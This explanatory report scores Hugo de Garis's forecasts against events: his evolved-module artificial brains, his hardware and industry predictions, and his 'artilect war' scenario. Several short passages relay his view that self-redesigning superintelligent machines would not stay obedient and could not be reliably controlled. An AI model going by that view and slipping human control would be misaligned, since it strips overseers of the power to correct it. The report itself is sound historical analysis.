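# Hugo de Garis's forecasts about artificial brains and the artilect war, scored against events

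## Who Hugo de Garis is and how his forecasts can be scored

Hugo de Garis (born 1947) is a retired Australian artificial intelligence researcher. He spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to build "artificial brains", while warning that work like his own would lead to a war that would kill billions. He calls machines far more intelligent than any human "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He forecasts that humanity will divide during the twenty-first century over whether to build them. The Cosmists want to build artilects even at the risk of human extinction, while the Terrans oppose ever building them because of that risk. He expects the two sides to go to war late in the century.

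De Garis has made such forecasts since 1989, so many of them can now be checked. They cover the machines he promised to build, the hardware and industry he expected to develop around such machines, and the politics he thought would follow.

### Career

De Garis trained in theoretical physics before he turned to AI, and earned his doctorate at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. The Krasnow Institute, a research centre at George Mason University where he gave a seminar in 1999, dates the doctorate to 1991; other accounts give 1992. From 1993 to 2000 he worked at ATR, a telecommunications research institute in Kansai Science City, Japan. He headed a "Brain Builder Group" there and ran the CAM-Brain Project, his attempt to evolve a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. In 2000 he moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt the next year.

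He then taught at Utah State University until 2006, and later at Wuhan University and Xiamen University in China. In 2008 he began a four-year "China-Brain Project" with a grant of 3 million yuan, about $436,000. He retired in late 2010, before the four years were up.

The Krasnow Institute's biography also credits him with creating research fields, including evolvable hardware (1992) and artificial brains (1993). Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so these claims probably come from him.

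Hugo de Garis builds artificial brains and predicts that building them will end in slaughter, a conflict he has never avoided discussing. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) wrote that he would love to be remembered as the "father of the artificial brain" but not as the "father of gigadeath", his word for a death toll in the billions. He saw no case for stopping yet. He thought that for the next 30 years or so, brain-based computers would clean houses, teach children and create too much wealth for anyone to suppress them, and that the danger would come later. Most of his forecasts predict a few decades of benefit followed by catastrophe, so the optimistic ones were the first to come due.

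### The texts, 1989 to 2026

He has told the same story many times, and each telling added something.

- 1989: A magazine cover story asked what would happen if AI succeeded. In May of the same year he wrote a companion piece for philosophers, which appeared a year later. There de Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, named the two camps (the Terrans were still "Terras") and expected a bitter conflict between them on "a planetary and military scale".
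- From 1993: The technical papers on the CAM-Brain Project put a size and a year on the machine. The title of one from 1996 promises a billion neurons by 2001.
- 1995: An essay on "Cosmism" gave the pro-artilect side a doctrine. In a passage from his website that Leitl reposted to a mailing list in early 1997, de Garis admits to being a Cosmist "deep down" and predicts that the doctrine will dominate the global politics of the century to come.
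- 1997: Two interviews in *Wired* took the forecast to a general readership. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised the first on the day it appeared: the Cosmists flee into space to build their artilects, and the Terrans go after them to destroy them. Eight years earlier de Garis had offered emigration to a distant planet as a possible way out of the conflict.
- February 2001: The essay from Starlab carried an estimate of the dead. De Garis took about 200 million political deaths in the twentieth century, extended the curve to the weapons of the late twenty-first, and arrived at billions.
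- 2001: In the online draft of his book, de Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, supplied a route from the present to the conflict. Household robots improve with every model until their owners grow uneasy, while rivalry between the United States and China keeps either government from calling a halt.
- 2005: ETC Publications printed the book.
- 2008: For a conference on artificial general intelligence, de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a paper with the same title as the book, cut the argument down to numbered steps. He gave a separate set of arguments to a third camp, the people who want to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. He called them "Cyborgs"; Cyborgist is the clearer word for someone who holds the view.

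De Garis has also appeared on film and television, including on the Discovery Channel in 2000, in the documentary *Building Gods*, and in the BBC programme *Human V2.0*, where he took the pessimistic side and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took the optimistic one. He continued to give long interviews after he retired. In *Hugo de Garis on AI*, Danaylov (2012) talked with him for 90 minutes about Moore's law, the hardware and software that AI would need, and why experts fail to foresee what is coming.

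De Garis made his latest public statements in 2026, when he debated the AI researcher Ben Goertzel for Future Day, an annual futurist event. Adam Ford moderated the debate, which covered whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* lists more than twenty minutes for de Garis's opening in its running order and describes the event as a sequel to a discussion the two held the year before.

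A 90-minute interview with Roman Yampolskiy followed on 10 June. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligent AI. According to the summary in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), de Garis is impressed by current AI systems and treats them almost as intellectual companions. He doubts that humanity can guarantee lasting control over machines that keep improving themselves, and he remains torn between the two camps.

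Very little of this is new. In 1989 he already thought it naive to expect a machine that redesigns itself to obey, and in February 2001 he described himself as both a Cosmist and a Terran. Only his confidence may have changed. In 2008 he wrote that the war *will* kill billions, while a later summary by the Lifeboat Foundation says he warns that humanity *may* face it. The later wording is the summariser's, so it is weak evidence that he has softened.

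### The terms

The artificial brains depend on a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps the best of many candidate solutions, varies them at random and repeats. Suppose the task is to find a row of eight digits that are all 1s, and the only feedback is the number of 1s in each row, which doesn't show which digits to change. The program starts with random rows, say 01100100, 00010001 and 11010110, which score 3, 2 and 5. It keeps the third row, makes some copies and flips one digit at random in each. One copy becomes 11110110 and scores 6, while another becomes 11010010 and scores 4. The program keeps the row that scored 6, discards the others and repeats the process until a row scores 8.

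In de Garis's work, the digits describe a circuit, and the score measures how well the circuit does its job. In *An artificial brain*, de Garis and Korkin (2001) call this combination of genetic algorithms and programmable chips "evolvable hardware". The chips were field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits an engineer can rewire by loading new data. Michael Korkin's company, Genobyte, built the machine de Garis had specified.

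De Garis evolved modules, small neural networks that each handled one task, and meant to join thousands of them together. Each module grew inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which every cell changes state by fixed rules that depend on its neighbours. The CAM-Brain Project grew and evolved its modules, of about 1,000 neurons each, on an FPGA computer called the CAM-Brain Machine, or CBM.

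Goertzel identified a weakness in the method early, in *Hugo de Garis*, a profile from the Starlab years. The user must specify exactly which outputs a network should give for which inputs, but plenty of learning doesn't work that way. His example was learning to deal with other minds.

De Garis's central political term is "species dominance," by which he means the question of whether humans or machines should be the dominant species. Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists each answer it differently.

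De Garis's definition of "artilect" has changed over time. In the 1989 essay he first applied the word to any machine that can "think", then narrowed it to machines able to modify themselves, and explicitly excluded intelligent machines that stay obedient. By 2001 he was using it to mean a "godlike massively intelligent machine", trillions of trillions of times above the human level.

The 2008 paper contains the arithmetic for that figure. De Garis gives the human brain 10^11 neurons, each with 10^4 connections that signal at up to 10 bits a second, for a total of 10^16 bits a second. A handheld device that stores one bit on every atom would process about 10^40 bits a second, which is 10^24, or a trillion trillion, times as many. But this compares processing rates, and de Garis conceded in his Starlab essay that speed and size do not automatically amount to intelligence. A machine that could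 outthink every human and redesign itself would be an artilect by the 1989 definition but might fall short of the later one by twenty orders of magnitude. A fair test of a forecast therefore uses the meaning "artilect" had when he wrote it.

### The scoring rule

De Garis's forecasts mix several kinds of claim, and a single score would hide the differences between them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count as a prediction any statement about future AI that events could prove false. They sort predictions into four types, all of which de Garis made. His remark in 1989 that the time frame for artilects was "20 to 50 years from now" is a timeline. The billion-neuron brain was a plan, which is a claim that a given course of action will reach its goal. The artilect war is a scenario, which is a claim that certain events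 will follow if certain conditions arise. His view that humans could never be sure of an advanced artilect's attitude towards them is a general statement about the subject, with no date.

Armstrong and colleagues also advise stating hidden assumptions, since a forecast doesn't apply to futures in which its assumptions are false. In the 2001 draft, de Garis expects the artilect to result from a series of steps: chips shrink until one atom stores one bit, quantum computers come into use, neuroscientists use molecular-scale tools to learn how the brain works, and brain builders copy the principles into machines. Each step can turn out right or wrong separately. If machines overtake people with little help from neuroscience, and memory chips never get near the atomic scale, de Garis would have predicted the outcome correctly for the wrong reasons.

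Splitting a forecast gives the scorer room to cheat, which Armstrong and colleagues also warn against. The aim is to score the most reasonable testable version of a claim, without making it harder or easier to satisfy in order to get a preferred result. An admirer could score the billion-neuron brain as a success by counting any large neural network as one, while a critic could score the forecast of useful household machines as a failure by insisting on a humanoid robot.

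The rule that follows from all this is short. A claim earns a score if it has a date and a test. The date runs from when de Garis wrote the text, not from when a publisher printed it, so "20 to 50 years" from May 1989 means 2009 to 2039. The verdicts are these:

- Held: the event happened by the date, roughly as he described it.
- Came true late or by other means: the event happened, but after the date or by a route he did not foresee.
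- Failed: the date has passed and the event has not happened.
- Open: the date has not yet arrived.
- Untestable: the claim has no date or no clear test.

This report labels conditional claims as conditional. If the condition has not been met, the claim has neither held nor failed. It stays open while there is still time for the condition to be met, and becomes untestable when that time runs out.

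De Garis's later accounts of his promises are not enough to establish how those promises turned out, because forecasters can misjudge their own records. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Kurzweil's old predictions and found that the predictions were surprisingly good but Kurzweil's own grading of them was very inaccurate.

The risk in scoring de Garis's forecasts is missing an unannounced change of target. In the 1997 seminar abstract *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, he expected to reach a billion neurons on time, by 2001. Two years later, in the abstract for *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, he called the billion neurons the project's "original aim". In February 2001 he promised nearly 100 million neurons, with a billion to follow in about four years. The billion-neuron forecasts for 2001 and about 2005 are separate, and the later one does not cancel the earlier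 one.

The date of a forecast in *The Artilect War* depends on which version it comes from. The free online text is headed "Second Version, 2001" and gives de Garis's Utah State address, but most people who cite the book cite the 2005 edition. A claim from the free text therefore dates from 2001, unless someone has checked that the printed book repeats it. The four-year difference can change whether a forecast counts as correct. In the 2001 draft, for example, de Garis asks readers to imagine that "in about a decade from now" millions of people own household robots that talk quite well. That forecast should be tested against about 2011, or about 2015 if the printed edition repeats the same words.

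## The artificial brain promised for 2001 and its successors

In 1993 de Garis set the goal of building an artificial brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most neural networks of the time had tens or hundreds. In *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), de Garis traced the idea to his doctoral work, in which he evolved small networks to steer a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy. One network made Lizzy walk straight, others made it turn, peck at food or mate, and another set detected prey and predators. Nearly every network he tried to evolve worked, but each one he added slowed the simulation on his Macintosh. With more than about a dozen it became impractical, so he concluded he needed faster hardware.

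### How the method worked

A network in the CAM-Brain Project began as a short trail of cells in a cellular automaton. Growth signals travelled down the middle of the trail, and each one that reached the end made the trail extend, turn or split. Where two trails collided, they could form a synapse, a junction that passes signals from one neuron to another. After growth finished, the program sent neural signals through the network and scored it by comparing its output with the output de Garis wanted. The sequence of growth signals was the network's "chromosome". To grow the next generation, the genetic algorithm copied the chromosomes of the best-scoring networks and varied them.

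Only the growth signals evolved. De Garis wrote the rules of the automaton by hand. Under one of them, a cell in state 1 whose four neighbours are in states 2, 2, 2 and 5 changes to state 5, which moves a signal one cell along the trail. He needed rules for every way in which trails could meet, even after he confined them to a grid to cut down the possibilities. The two-dimensional version, which he finished in the summer of 1994, took 11,000 rules. Trails on a plane can't get past one another, so a brain with many connected modules needed three dimensions, and by April 1996 the three-dimensional rules numbered more than 160,000. (De Garis and Korkin later gave the figure as "over 60,000", but the count from 1996 dates from when he was writing the rules.)

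Each of those rules had to work in 24 orientations, which made nearly 4 million in all. De Garis was then using the CAM-8, a cellular automata computer from MIT, which looked up each cell's next state in a table with room for about 65,000 entries. De Garis and Korkin also saw no way to build the rules directly into a chip, and wanted a model with few enough rules to fit.

*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes the replacement, called CoDi-1Bit (for "collect and distribute"). A neuron took up one cell, and trails shrank from three cells wide to one. Every cell held its own six bits of growth instructions. Incoming signals raised or lowered a neuron's running count, and the neuron fired when the count passed a threshold. Neural signals were cut from 8 bits to one, so a neuron either fired or stayed silent. A module was a cube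 of 24 by 24 by 24 cells (13,824), with room for up to 1,152 neurons. De Garis and his colleagues conceded that the one-bit limit was "rather severe" but accepted it because it fitted the chips.

### The arithmetic of 1996

The 1996 paper contains the calculation behind the billion figure. A CAM-8 updated 200 million cells a second. De Garis assumed that the speed and density of electronic components would each double every two years. Over eight years, each would increase by a factor of 16, so a 2001 machine would update 200 million × 16 × 16 = 51.2 billion cells a second.

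He compared this with the work required. Under the old rules, about 40 neurons fitted into a million cells. Growing and testing one network took 1,000 updates of every cell, and a run of 10 networks over 100 generations took 1,000 such tests. A run therefore took a trillion cell updates for 40 neurons, or about eight minutes on ten CAM-8s. If the work grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a million neurons would take ten CAM-8s nearly five months, but ten 2001 machines only 13.6 hours. A billion neurons would take ten 2001 machines about 19 months, and a hundred of them two months.

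This calculation mistakenly uses eight years of doubling, the length of the whole project. De Garis was writing in December 1995, when six years remained. Doubling every year for six years gives a factor of 64 instead of 256, so the machine of 2001 should have managed 12.8 billion updates a second, and ten of them would have needed more than six years to evolve a billion neurons.

The hardware beat even the generous figure for speed. In 1999 the CBM updated about 130 billion cells a second, two and a half times the forecast for 2001, without the nanoscale electronics that de Garis had thought he would probably need.

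Genobyte built four CBMs. Together they could update about 520 billion cells a second, close to the 512 billion of the ten imaginary machines, so by the 1996 reasoning they could have evolved a billion neurons in 19 months. The new model required far less computation because it had one neuron for every 12 cells instead of every 25,000. Evolving one module took at most 829 billion cell updates, or about six seconds on one CBM, so a single machine could have evolved every module it had room for in five days.

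The design work, rather than the machine's speed, held de Garis back. He pointed out that the 1996 estimates left out human thinking time, and he had no clear idea what a billion evolved neurons should do. "Even evolving a thousand neurons raises the same question," he wrote. For every module, somebody had to choose a task, the input signals, the desired output and the links to other modules. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour per module. At that rate, 64,000 modules would take 32,000 hours of human work, compared with five days of machine time.

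### The shrinking targets

In December 1998 de Garis and his co-authors expected at most 40 million neurons, though they added that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". A year later the figure was 75 million. Both figures are based on how many modules the machine's memory could store. The 1998 design could store 32,768 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, or about 38 million neurons. The specification in *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) raised the number of modules to 64,640, which gives 74.5 million. These totals assume that every module has been evolved and contains as many neurons as its cube can hold.

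The hardware ran one module at a time, passing signals through it and storing the outputs before loading the next. It was fast enough to update every cell in a full memory almost 150 times a second, but nobody filled the memory. De Garis and his colleagues reported results only from single modules, which had at most 1,152 neurons, about a millionth of the goal. De Garis did grow much larger masses of neurons. In April 1996 he had a poster showing 100,000 of them, and in a 1997 abstract he reported circuits with 10 million, but he named no task that they performed.

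| Written | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | A billion-neuron brain by 2001 | Single modules of up to 1,152 neurons | Failed |
| April 1996 | A grown network of a million neurons in about a year | De Garis reported 10 million in 1997 | Held |
| 1997 | CBM finished by the end of the year | Genobyte finished it in 1999 | Came true late |
| 1997 | Robot kitten built that year, its 10,000 modules evolved in 1998 | Still a design in 2000 | Failed |
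| December 1998 | First artificial brain, for the kitten, in 1999 | No such brain | Failed |
| 2000 | Kitten running around the laboratory in about two years | Project ended in 2001 | Failed |
| February 2001 | Nearly 100 million neurons, then a billion by about 2005 | No successor machine reached either figure | Failed |

### What the modules could do

Most of the known results come from software simulations of the CBM. De Garis and his colleagues began with an exclusive OR, a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They thought failure on something so simple would cast doubt on the whole approach. They tested each of the four input combinations for 64 clock ticks, so a perfect module would score 256. The best module scored 240 after about 20 generations. It lost 15 points while the first signals were still crossing the module and one to a stray pulse, so it had in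 effect solved the problem.

A timer had to stay silent for 30 ticks, fire for 20, then stay silent for another 20. Evolution produced a perfect one in about 150 generations, and in about 50 once the team packed the neurons more densely.

They were proudest of a line-motion detector modelled on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize for discoveries about how the brain processes vision. Certain cells in a cat's visual system fire when a line moves past at a particular angle and speed. Over 90 ticks, the evolved module fired 35 more times when a line swept across a grid of 12 by 12 neurons than when 12 random points lit up at each tick. This was an easy comparison because the team tested the line only against noise, and not against lines at other angles or speeds, which a cat's cells can distinguish.

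Buller and colleagues set a stricter test for a memory unit. Four pulses on one input had to switch it on, and four on another had to switch it off. It responded perfectly to 32 test signals that had not been used to evolve it, so it had learned more than a fixed set of examples.

Experiments on the real machine followed in 2001. *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001) and *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (De Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) report that the hardware completed a run of 100 networks over 100 generations in a few seconds. That nearly confirms the speed de Garis had promised, which was about one second. Both papers are about the quality of single modules, which had to be adequate before anyone could connect thousands of them into a brain.

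The robot kitten was meant to demonstrate such a brain. It was to be about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors and a radio link to the CBM. De Garis and his co-authors wrote that they chose a cute robot partly to attract media attention and, through it, funding after 2001. In Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, de Garis says that once they present the machine, "the project will move from science fiction to science fact".

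The modules could not control movement for as long as the kitten needed. When de Garis and Korkin evolved a module to follow a random curve, it stayed fairly close to the curve for a while and then lost it, a limit they called the module's "evolvable capacity". So they planned to divide each of the kitten's movements into slices of time and evolve a separate module for each slice. With 23 motors and hundreds of behaviours, the number of modules would have risen quickly. They also planned to work out the movements in commercial simulation software, because testing every candidate on a real robot would have been far too slow. Part of the job would then have depended on the slow software evolution that de Garis had wanted the CBM to replace.

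### Why the project stopped

De Garis blamed money and people for the failure. Broderick (2002) reposted his explanation to a mailing list under the title *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. By his account, Starlab bought a CBM for half a million dollars and received it in the summer of 2000. The old building had poor air conditioning, and switching on the machine often cut the power. The machine worked properly after the laboratory moved, but Starlab had not paid the full price, so the supplier switched it off over the internet. Starlab then went bankrupt. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month. He called the result "breath taking" and believed that brain building could have succeeded in 2001 or 2002.

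This is one side of a quarrel, but parts of it have outside support. Goertzel's profile, *Hugo de Garis*, written before the collapse, mentions serious funding problems and says Starlab paid de Garis's salary without properly backing the machine. The bankruptcy is a good explanation for why his experiments stopped in 2001.

It does not explain why the target of a billion neurons was abandoned, because de Garis had already cut it to 40 million by December 1998, more than a year before he moved to Starlab. It also does not explain why nobody built a large brain on the other CBMs. De Garis said there were four of these machines, in Japan, Europe and the United States, and he supposed that most of them were unused. The one in Japan had been in use for research since December 1999.

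The technical limits would have remained even if Starlab had paid its bills. De Garis and his co-authors thought it "quite possible" that one-bit signals had made the modules less evolvable. He had got much better results in his doctoral work with signals of 8 to 10 bits, though even those networks had limits. A later machine could have restored the extra bits, but Xilinx had stopped making the chip the CBM depended on, and its new chips were harder to reconfigure in small pieces. The team also had yet to show that even a hundred evolved modules would work together. De Garis and Korkin thought that completing the kitten's brain in two years would take 16 designers. A month of running time was too little to test the idea, but a few more months would not have produced the brain.

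### The China-Brain Project

After turning to quantum computing in 2002, de Garis came back to evolved modules and got a second chance in China, without most of the obstacles he had blamed. *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, reports that by October 2008 the project at Xiamen University had about 20 people and a budget of 10.5 million yuan for 2008 to 2011, up from a first grant of 3 million. The team planned an artificial brain of 10,000 to 50,000 evolved modules, with thousands of pattern detectors and hundreds of behaviours. Instead of designing a robot, they bought the NAO, a walking machine from the French company Aldebaran that cost about $20,000.

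De Garis also dropped the cellular automaton and the one-bit signals. The new networks were ordinary ones whose connections and their weights (strengths) both evolved. Each neuron connected to only some of the others, because a fully connected network that took in a whole image would have needed hundreds of millions of connections.

After six months the team had working detectors. They photographed six people from five angles each, and evolved a network on three pictures of one person and three each of two others. The network then recognised the first person in new pictures. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95% of the time. These results are respectable, but they come from very small sets of pictures and, again, from single modules. The team used Aldebaran's own software to control the robot's 25 motors, whereas de Garis had planned to evolve modules to control the kitten's.

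The first "micro-brain", of about a dozen modules, had not yet been built. The plan was to go from 10 modules to 100 in the second year and to tens of thousands by the end of 2011. De Garis retired in late 2010, and the forecast failed because no robot controlled by tens of thousands of evolved modules appeared by the deadline.

This second failure counts against his account of the first. At half an hour per module, 20 people could have specified 50,000 modules in well under a year, and the project had four years, though it may have lost the last one to his retirement. It was already meant to have 100 modules working together by the end of 2009, but neither project made the leap from there to tens of thousands. The most likely reason is that the half-hour estimate covered only the easy part of the job, which was specifying individual modules such as a face detector. Nobody had a method for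 deciding which 50,000 modules would make up a brain.

### Who reached a billion neurons

Other groups did reach a billion artificial neurons, using different methods. In 2009 researchers at IBM simulated 1.6 billion on a supercomputer, connected in a pattern based on the mammalian cortex, though the simulation ran hundreds of times slower than a living brain. Engineers later built artificial neurons into neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells that communicate in pulses. Intel announced Hala Point, with room for 1.15 billion neurons, in April 2024. Zhejiang University followed in August 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which holds more than 2 billion.

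These totals, like the CBM's 75 million, measure the machine's size and do not show that it does anything brain-like. De Garis's forecast that someone would put a billion artificial neurons into one system came true, but late and by other means. His plan to evolve a working brain of that size failed, and nobody else has carried it out.

Today's leading AI systems do not consist of separately evolved modules either. Developers train them by gradient descent, which uses much more information from each trial than a genetic algorithm does. A genetic algorithm uses only a network's overall score, while gradient descent calculates whether making each connection slightly stronger or weaker would reduce the error, then adjusts them all. Ordinary gradient descent needs signals that can change by small amounts, so it would not have worked on CoDi's neurons, which either fire or do not.

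Training also removes most of the work that de Garis assigned to his designers. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a text, and the text contains the right answer. Nobody has to divide language into 64,000 tasks, write a target output for each and wire the results together. Evolutionary search is still used in narrower roles. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, evolves computer programs, but language models trained by gradient descent write the variations.

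One of de Garis's more general predictions came true. In 1996 he argued that people could use evolution to build systems too complex for anyone to design, as long as they had a score to improve, but that the results would be "black boxes" whose workings nobody understood. That describes today's large neural networks well, although they were built by methods other than evolution. He also expected this use of evolution to form the basis of most twenty-first-century technologies. That forecast is open until 2100, but his field has so far moved away from evolution.

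## Computer hardware, the brain-building industry and the date of superhuman machines

In the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis wrote that if he failed to build an artificial brain, others would succeed. He was confident because he expected a series of hardware advances to give humanity the means to build artilects before 2100.

### From Moore's law to a computer the size of an asteroid

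In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling. De Garis assumed it doubled every year or two. He wrote that if this continued until about 2020, a memory could store one bit on a single atom, with an excited atom standing for 1 and an unexcited atom for 0. An object the size of an apple would then hold about 10^24 bits.

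The difficulty is heat. In the 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information, which ordinary circuits do constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the three other pairs of inputs produced it. At room temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. That is negligible in a laptop, but the handheld machine that de Garis described in 2008 flips 10^40 bits a second. If every flip erased a bit, the machine would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and de Garis said it would explode.

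His solution was reversible computing, which erases nothing. The Fredkin gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs, and anyone who knows the outputs can work out the inputs. A computer made of such gates calculates an answer, copies it, then runs backwards to its starting state. This takes about twice as long, but in theory the only unavoidable heat comes from the copying.

A computer that gives off no heat does not have to be flat or small. De Garis imagined solid blocks of circuitry as large as a house, a city and finally an asteroid of 10^40 atoms. Nobody could assemble one atom by atom, because even an apple-sized one would take 30 million years at a billion atoms a second. He therefore expected artilects to grow, as embryos do, from a string of instructions that a genetic algorithm had selected.

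### Checking the sums

If each of 10^40 atoms switches once a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), the asteroid performs 10^55 operations a second. De Garis and Korkin compared this with 10^16 for a human brain and called the difference "roughly a trillion trillion trillion", or 10^36. The correct ratio is 10^39, so they understated it by a factor of 1,000. In the 2008 paper, the asteroid performs 10^52 operations a second, and the ratio is indeed 10^36.

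The asteroids' stated sizes do not match their atom counts either. A rock of 10^40 atoms would be about 6 kilometres across, but the 2001 draft describes it as hundreds of kilometres across. The 2008 figure requires only 10^37 atoms, which would make a rock roughly 600 metres across, but the paper describes it as "kilometers across". These errors do not weaken the argument much, because a change of a few orders of magnitude would still leave the machine far ahead of the brain.

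De Garis made a more serious error about thinking speed. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so he calculated that an artilect could do the work of a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds. He added that if it spread the work over the whole asteroid, it would need picoseconds or less. Light travels a third of a millimetre in a picosecond and takes 20 microseconds to cross 6 kilometres. Distant parts of the asteroid could not exchange a single signal in the time he allowed, so they could not work together. De Garis had himself used the speed of light to explain why chip makers shrink their circuits.

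Even a correct count of operations is a poor measure of intelligence, because a switch that flips at random can flip as often as one doing useful work. De Garis answered this objection from colleagues in the draft. He accepted that intelligence might take more than computing power, but thought this would only delay the outcome. He argued that intelligent machines must be possible because nature builds intelligent creatures out of molecules. Once neuroscientists had learned how the brain produces intelligence, he expected an "intelligence theory" to explain why Einstein was cleverer than other people and how to go further. By 2008 the best supercomputers were close to 10^16 bits a second and, as he admitted, far from intelligent, which was evidence that speed alone was not enough.

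He was right that something was missing, but neuroscience has not so far been the main source of it. The artificial neuron began as a simplified nerve cell, and research on animal vision influenced some early networks, but later advances came mostly from training larger networks on more data. The draft also reports a hope that by about 2020 scanners would detect individual synapses, allowing engineers to map a whole human brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, but they made it by slicing a dead fly's brain and photographing the slices with an electron microscope.

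### The hardware forecasts

In the 1996 CAM-Brain paper, de Garis expected "full blown nanotechnology" probably within a decade or so. He meant molecular machines that could build products of a trillion trillion parts. Five years later he wrote that many scientists expected the field to be well established by about 2020. Both dates have passed, and nobody has the molecular machines he described, though scientists can move single atoms with a microscope and fold DNA into tiny shapes.

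De Garis's forecast of one bit per atom by 2020 is harder to score. In 2017 researchers at IBM wrote a bit to a single holmium atom and read it back, but they needed a laboratory microscope and temperatures near absolute zero. De Garis was writing about mass memory chips, and those on sale in 2026 still use something like tens of millions of atoms for each bit.

He had made the forecast conditional on Moore's law lasting until 2020, which it roughly did. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in late 2000, and Nvidia's A100 had 54 billion in 2020. That is one doubling about every two years, partly because the A100 is a larger chip. But the extrapolation was faulty. A memory cell in 2001 covered about 0.15 square micrometres, and even a layer of silicon that size and only a tenth of a micrometre deep contains some 750 million atoms. Reducing that to one atom takes about 30 halvings.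 At one halving every year or two, that would happen between 2031 and 2061.

Reversible computing, which de Garis called inevitable, has barely left the laboratory. The London company Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered some of the energy its circuits used, but ordinary processors still erase bits. Known reversible circuits also lose more energy as heat the faster they switch, while his asteroid computer needs them to switch every femtosecond and give off almost no heat.

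Chip makers found another way to build in three dimensions. Since 2013 they have sold flash memory with cells stacked in layers, now hundreds deep. This memory doesn't need reversible logic because most of its cells are idle at any moment.

De Garis also thought that shrinking circuits would force the industry into quantum computing. A quantum register of N bits can hold a superposition, or blend, of all 2^N possible strings of 0s and 1s. In the statement that Broderick reposted in August 2002, de Garis said that a genetic algorithm only samples the possible "chromosomes", whereas his group had found a way to use superposition to score all of them at once. He therefore predicted that quantum computing would "largely kill off" evolutionary computing, his own field, though he added that his views were still evolving.

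The flaw is that measuring the register gives one string and its score, picked at random, and destroys the rest of the blend. The chance of getting the best string is then no better than with a blind guess. A method that Lov Grover published in 1996 raises the odds step by step, but the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of strings. De Garis's doctoral networks had chromosomes of 2,048 bits, so Grover's method would need around 10^308 steps to find a single best one. A genetic algorithm needs only tens of thousands of tests, because it looks for a good string instead of the best and exploits the fact that similar strings often have similar scores. Other researchers had proved by 1997 that no quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's when the scores have no such pattern.

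De Garis gave no date for his quantum forecast, and by 2008 he was using genetic algorithms again. Quantum computers have grown from the seven quantum bits he mentioned in 2001 to more than a thousand, but they have not replaced evolutionary methods or conventional chips.

Femtotechnology, which would use the particles inside atomic nuclei as parts for engineering at the scale of a femtometre (10^-15 metres), is even harder to score. In 2001 de Garis said humanity might or might not achieve it. It was still part of his argument in June 2026, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of his interview with Yampolskiy. He gives no date for it in any of these texts, and nobody has a working design.

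### The industry and the national projects

In 1996 de Garis expected brain building to rank with the oil, car and construction industries in twenty years. In an article that survives in a web copy dated February 2001, he and Korkin suggested a trillion-dollar world market for "brain based computing" within ten years or so. In his book draft of the same year, he forecast a market of that size within twenty years.

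No such industry existed in 2011 or 2016, and the AI market was still well short of a trillion dollars in 2021. In September 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast worldwide AI spending of nearly $1.5 trillion for that year and more than $2 trillion for 2026. Gartner's count is generous. It includes phones and personal computers with AI chips, and sales of AI models are only a small part of the total. But de Garis forecast a market for brain-like computing, including hardware, and nearly all of today's AI runs on artificial neural networks. On a fair reading, he got the size right and the date wrong by four to fifteen years.

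De Garis was wrong about which product would make the money. He expected it to be robots that did housework, and in the draft he predicted millions of talking ones within about a decade. By 2011 people had bought millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but these could not hold a conversation. He expected that by about 2021 machines would clean homes, talk, supply endless information and mind children. By then vacuum cleaners did some of the cleaning and smart speakers did some of the talking, but parents still needed people to mind their children. In *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), an article of his that a blogger reposted, de Garis moved the deadline to 2030, by which time he expected artificial brains for intelligent home robots to be among the world's biggest industries.

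De Garis also hoped that governments would build artificial brains. He and Korkin wrote that if the first artificial brain succeeded, national brain-building organisations on the scale of NASA were likely within five to ten years. They had already named these the A-Brain, E-Brain, J-Brain and C-Brain Projects, for America, Europe, Japan and China. The first brain did not succeed, so the forecast's condition was never met.

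All four later started brain programmes. The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. The United States announced its BRAIN Initiative in 2013, Japan began Brain/MINDS in 2014, and China's main programme started in 2021. The European project built brain-inspired computers and the Chinese one supports research on them, but most of the work is neuroscience: recording from neurons, mapping circuits and studying disease. Companies took on the NASA-sized engineering effort instead. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each invested well over $50 billion in 2025, much of it in AI data centres, while NASA spends about $25 billion a year.

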